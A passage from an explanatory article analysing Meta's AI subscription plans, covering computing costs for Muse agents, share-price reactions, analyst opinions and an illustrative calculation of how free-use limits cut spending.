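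But cutting the cost per user to a tenth may not reduce Meta's total spending. Zuckerberg also wants enough computing over the next few years to serve more than a billion Muse users, about a hundred times as many as had set it up by October. Serving a hundred times as many users at a tenth of the cost each would cost ten times as much in total, and more if people gave their agents more to do.

The forecast is also about Muse, and Zuckerberg didn't promise the same gain for images and videos in Meta AI. If those became ten times cheaper to produce, Meta would make more money from each Core subscriber but might have more trouble keeping subscribers. Its rivals would probably have cheaper computing too and could raise their free limits. Meta would then have to offer more for the same price.

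Tenfold gains do happen in AI, but this is a company's forecast about its own product, made to investors worried about costs. Eastmoney's summary of the call suggests that Meta's AI business might start to add revenue in 2027 but will take longer to earn money on a large scale.

### How did investors react?

Meta's shares rose by more than 3% on 27 May, the day it announced the subscriptions. The Next Web took the rise as a sign that investors saw paid AI as a plausible way for Meta to recover some of its spending on AI infrastructure. Investors had sold the shares in April, when Meta raised its spending forecast.

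Meta has about 2.57 billion shares, so at an example price of $600 each, the 3% rise would have added $46 billion to its value. That is nearly ten years of revenue from 50 million Core subscribers. Investors may have been hoping for a much larger business later, or they may have been reacting partly to something else, and one day's trading isn't enough to tell which.

Later share price reactions were weaker. Meta's shares fell 0.1% on the day in June when Truist published its $20 billion forecast, then rose 0.2% overnight. In October, the shares rose after the market closed even though Meta had reported negative free cash flow. Gerut reported a rise of more than 5% shortly after the results, and Veiga later reported 2.9%. Gerut says investors were looking at revenue growth and early interest in Meta's AI tools.

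Bank of America, which has a favourable view of Meta, called consumer subscriptions and services for companies significant new sources of revenue, according to a summary in *Meta*, a thread on the investment site Inderes. Goldman Sachs said in September that Meta was leaving a "wall of worry" behind and was well placed to earn money from its computing. Melissa Otto of S&P Global was more cautious before the October results, saying investors still wanted to know how the spending would earn them a return.

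### So what are the plans for?

Recouping AI spending from users may be one reason Meta sells subscriptions, but if it were the main reason, 15 million subscriptions and trials would be a very poor start toward covering $140 billion a year. Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg rolls out a bizarre new update for Meta users* (2026) reasonably argues that subscriptions let Meta recoup this spending directly, without relying entirely on advertisers, and that subscription income is more predictable than advertising income.

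Reassuring investors is a more achievable goal. Meta can show that some people will pay for its AI long before their payments cover the cost of a data centre. The timing fits this goal, since Meta announced the plans four weeks after its higher spending forecast had upset shareholders. However, by the announcement it had been testing Instagram Plus for two months, so it can't have created the whole programme in response to their reaction.

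The Next Web suggested that Meta One could eventually become the "billing layer" for AI agents, letting customers who already pay for extra pictures add an agent to the same bill. This was a sensible reading in May, when Helen Ma was talking about selling agents alongside the subscriptions, but it looks weaker now that Meta sells Muse through separate plans. Meta could still combine the two offerings, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more subscriptions through the company's smart glasses.

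The best explanation for the AI plans themselves is that Meta wants to limit expensive use. A limit on free images and videos can save money even if hardly anyone subscribes.

Suppose 100 people would each use $10 more computing a month than the free limit allows. Without a limit, that extra use would cost Meta $1,000. If five of them buy Core and the other 95 stop at the limit, Meta receives about $40 from the five, spends $50 on their extra use, and saves $950 on the rest. The subscriptions lose about $10 before commission, but Meta is about $990 better off than it would be without a limit.

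The numbers are invented, but they show why Meta could be happy with an AI plan that few people buy. However, some of the 95 might go to ChatGPT or Gemini for their pictures and then start using it for everything else. Rationing doesn't explain the app plans, because an extra pinned chat costs Meta almost nothing. Meta probably sells those plans because some people will pay for them.
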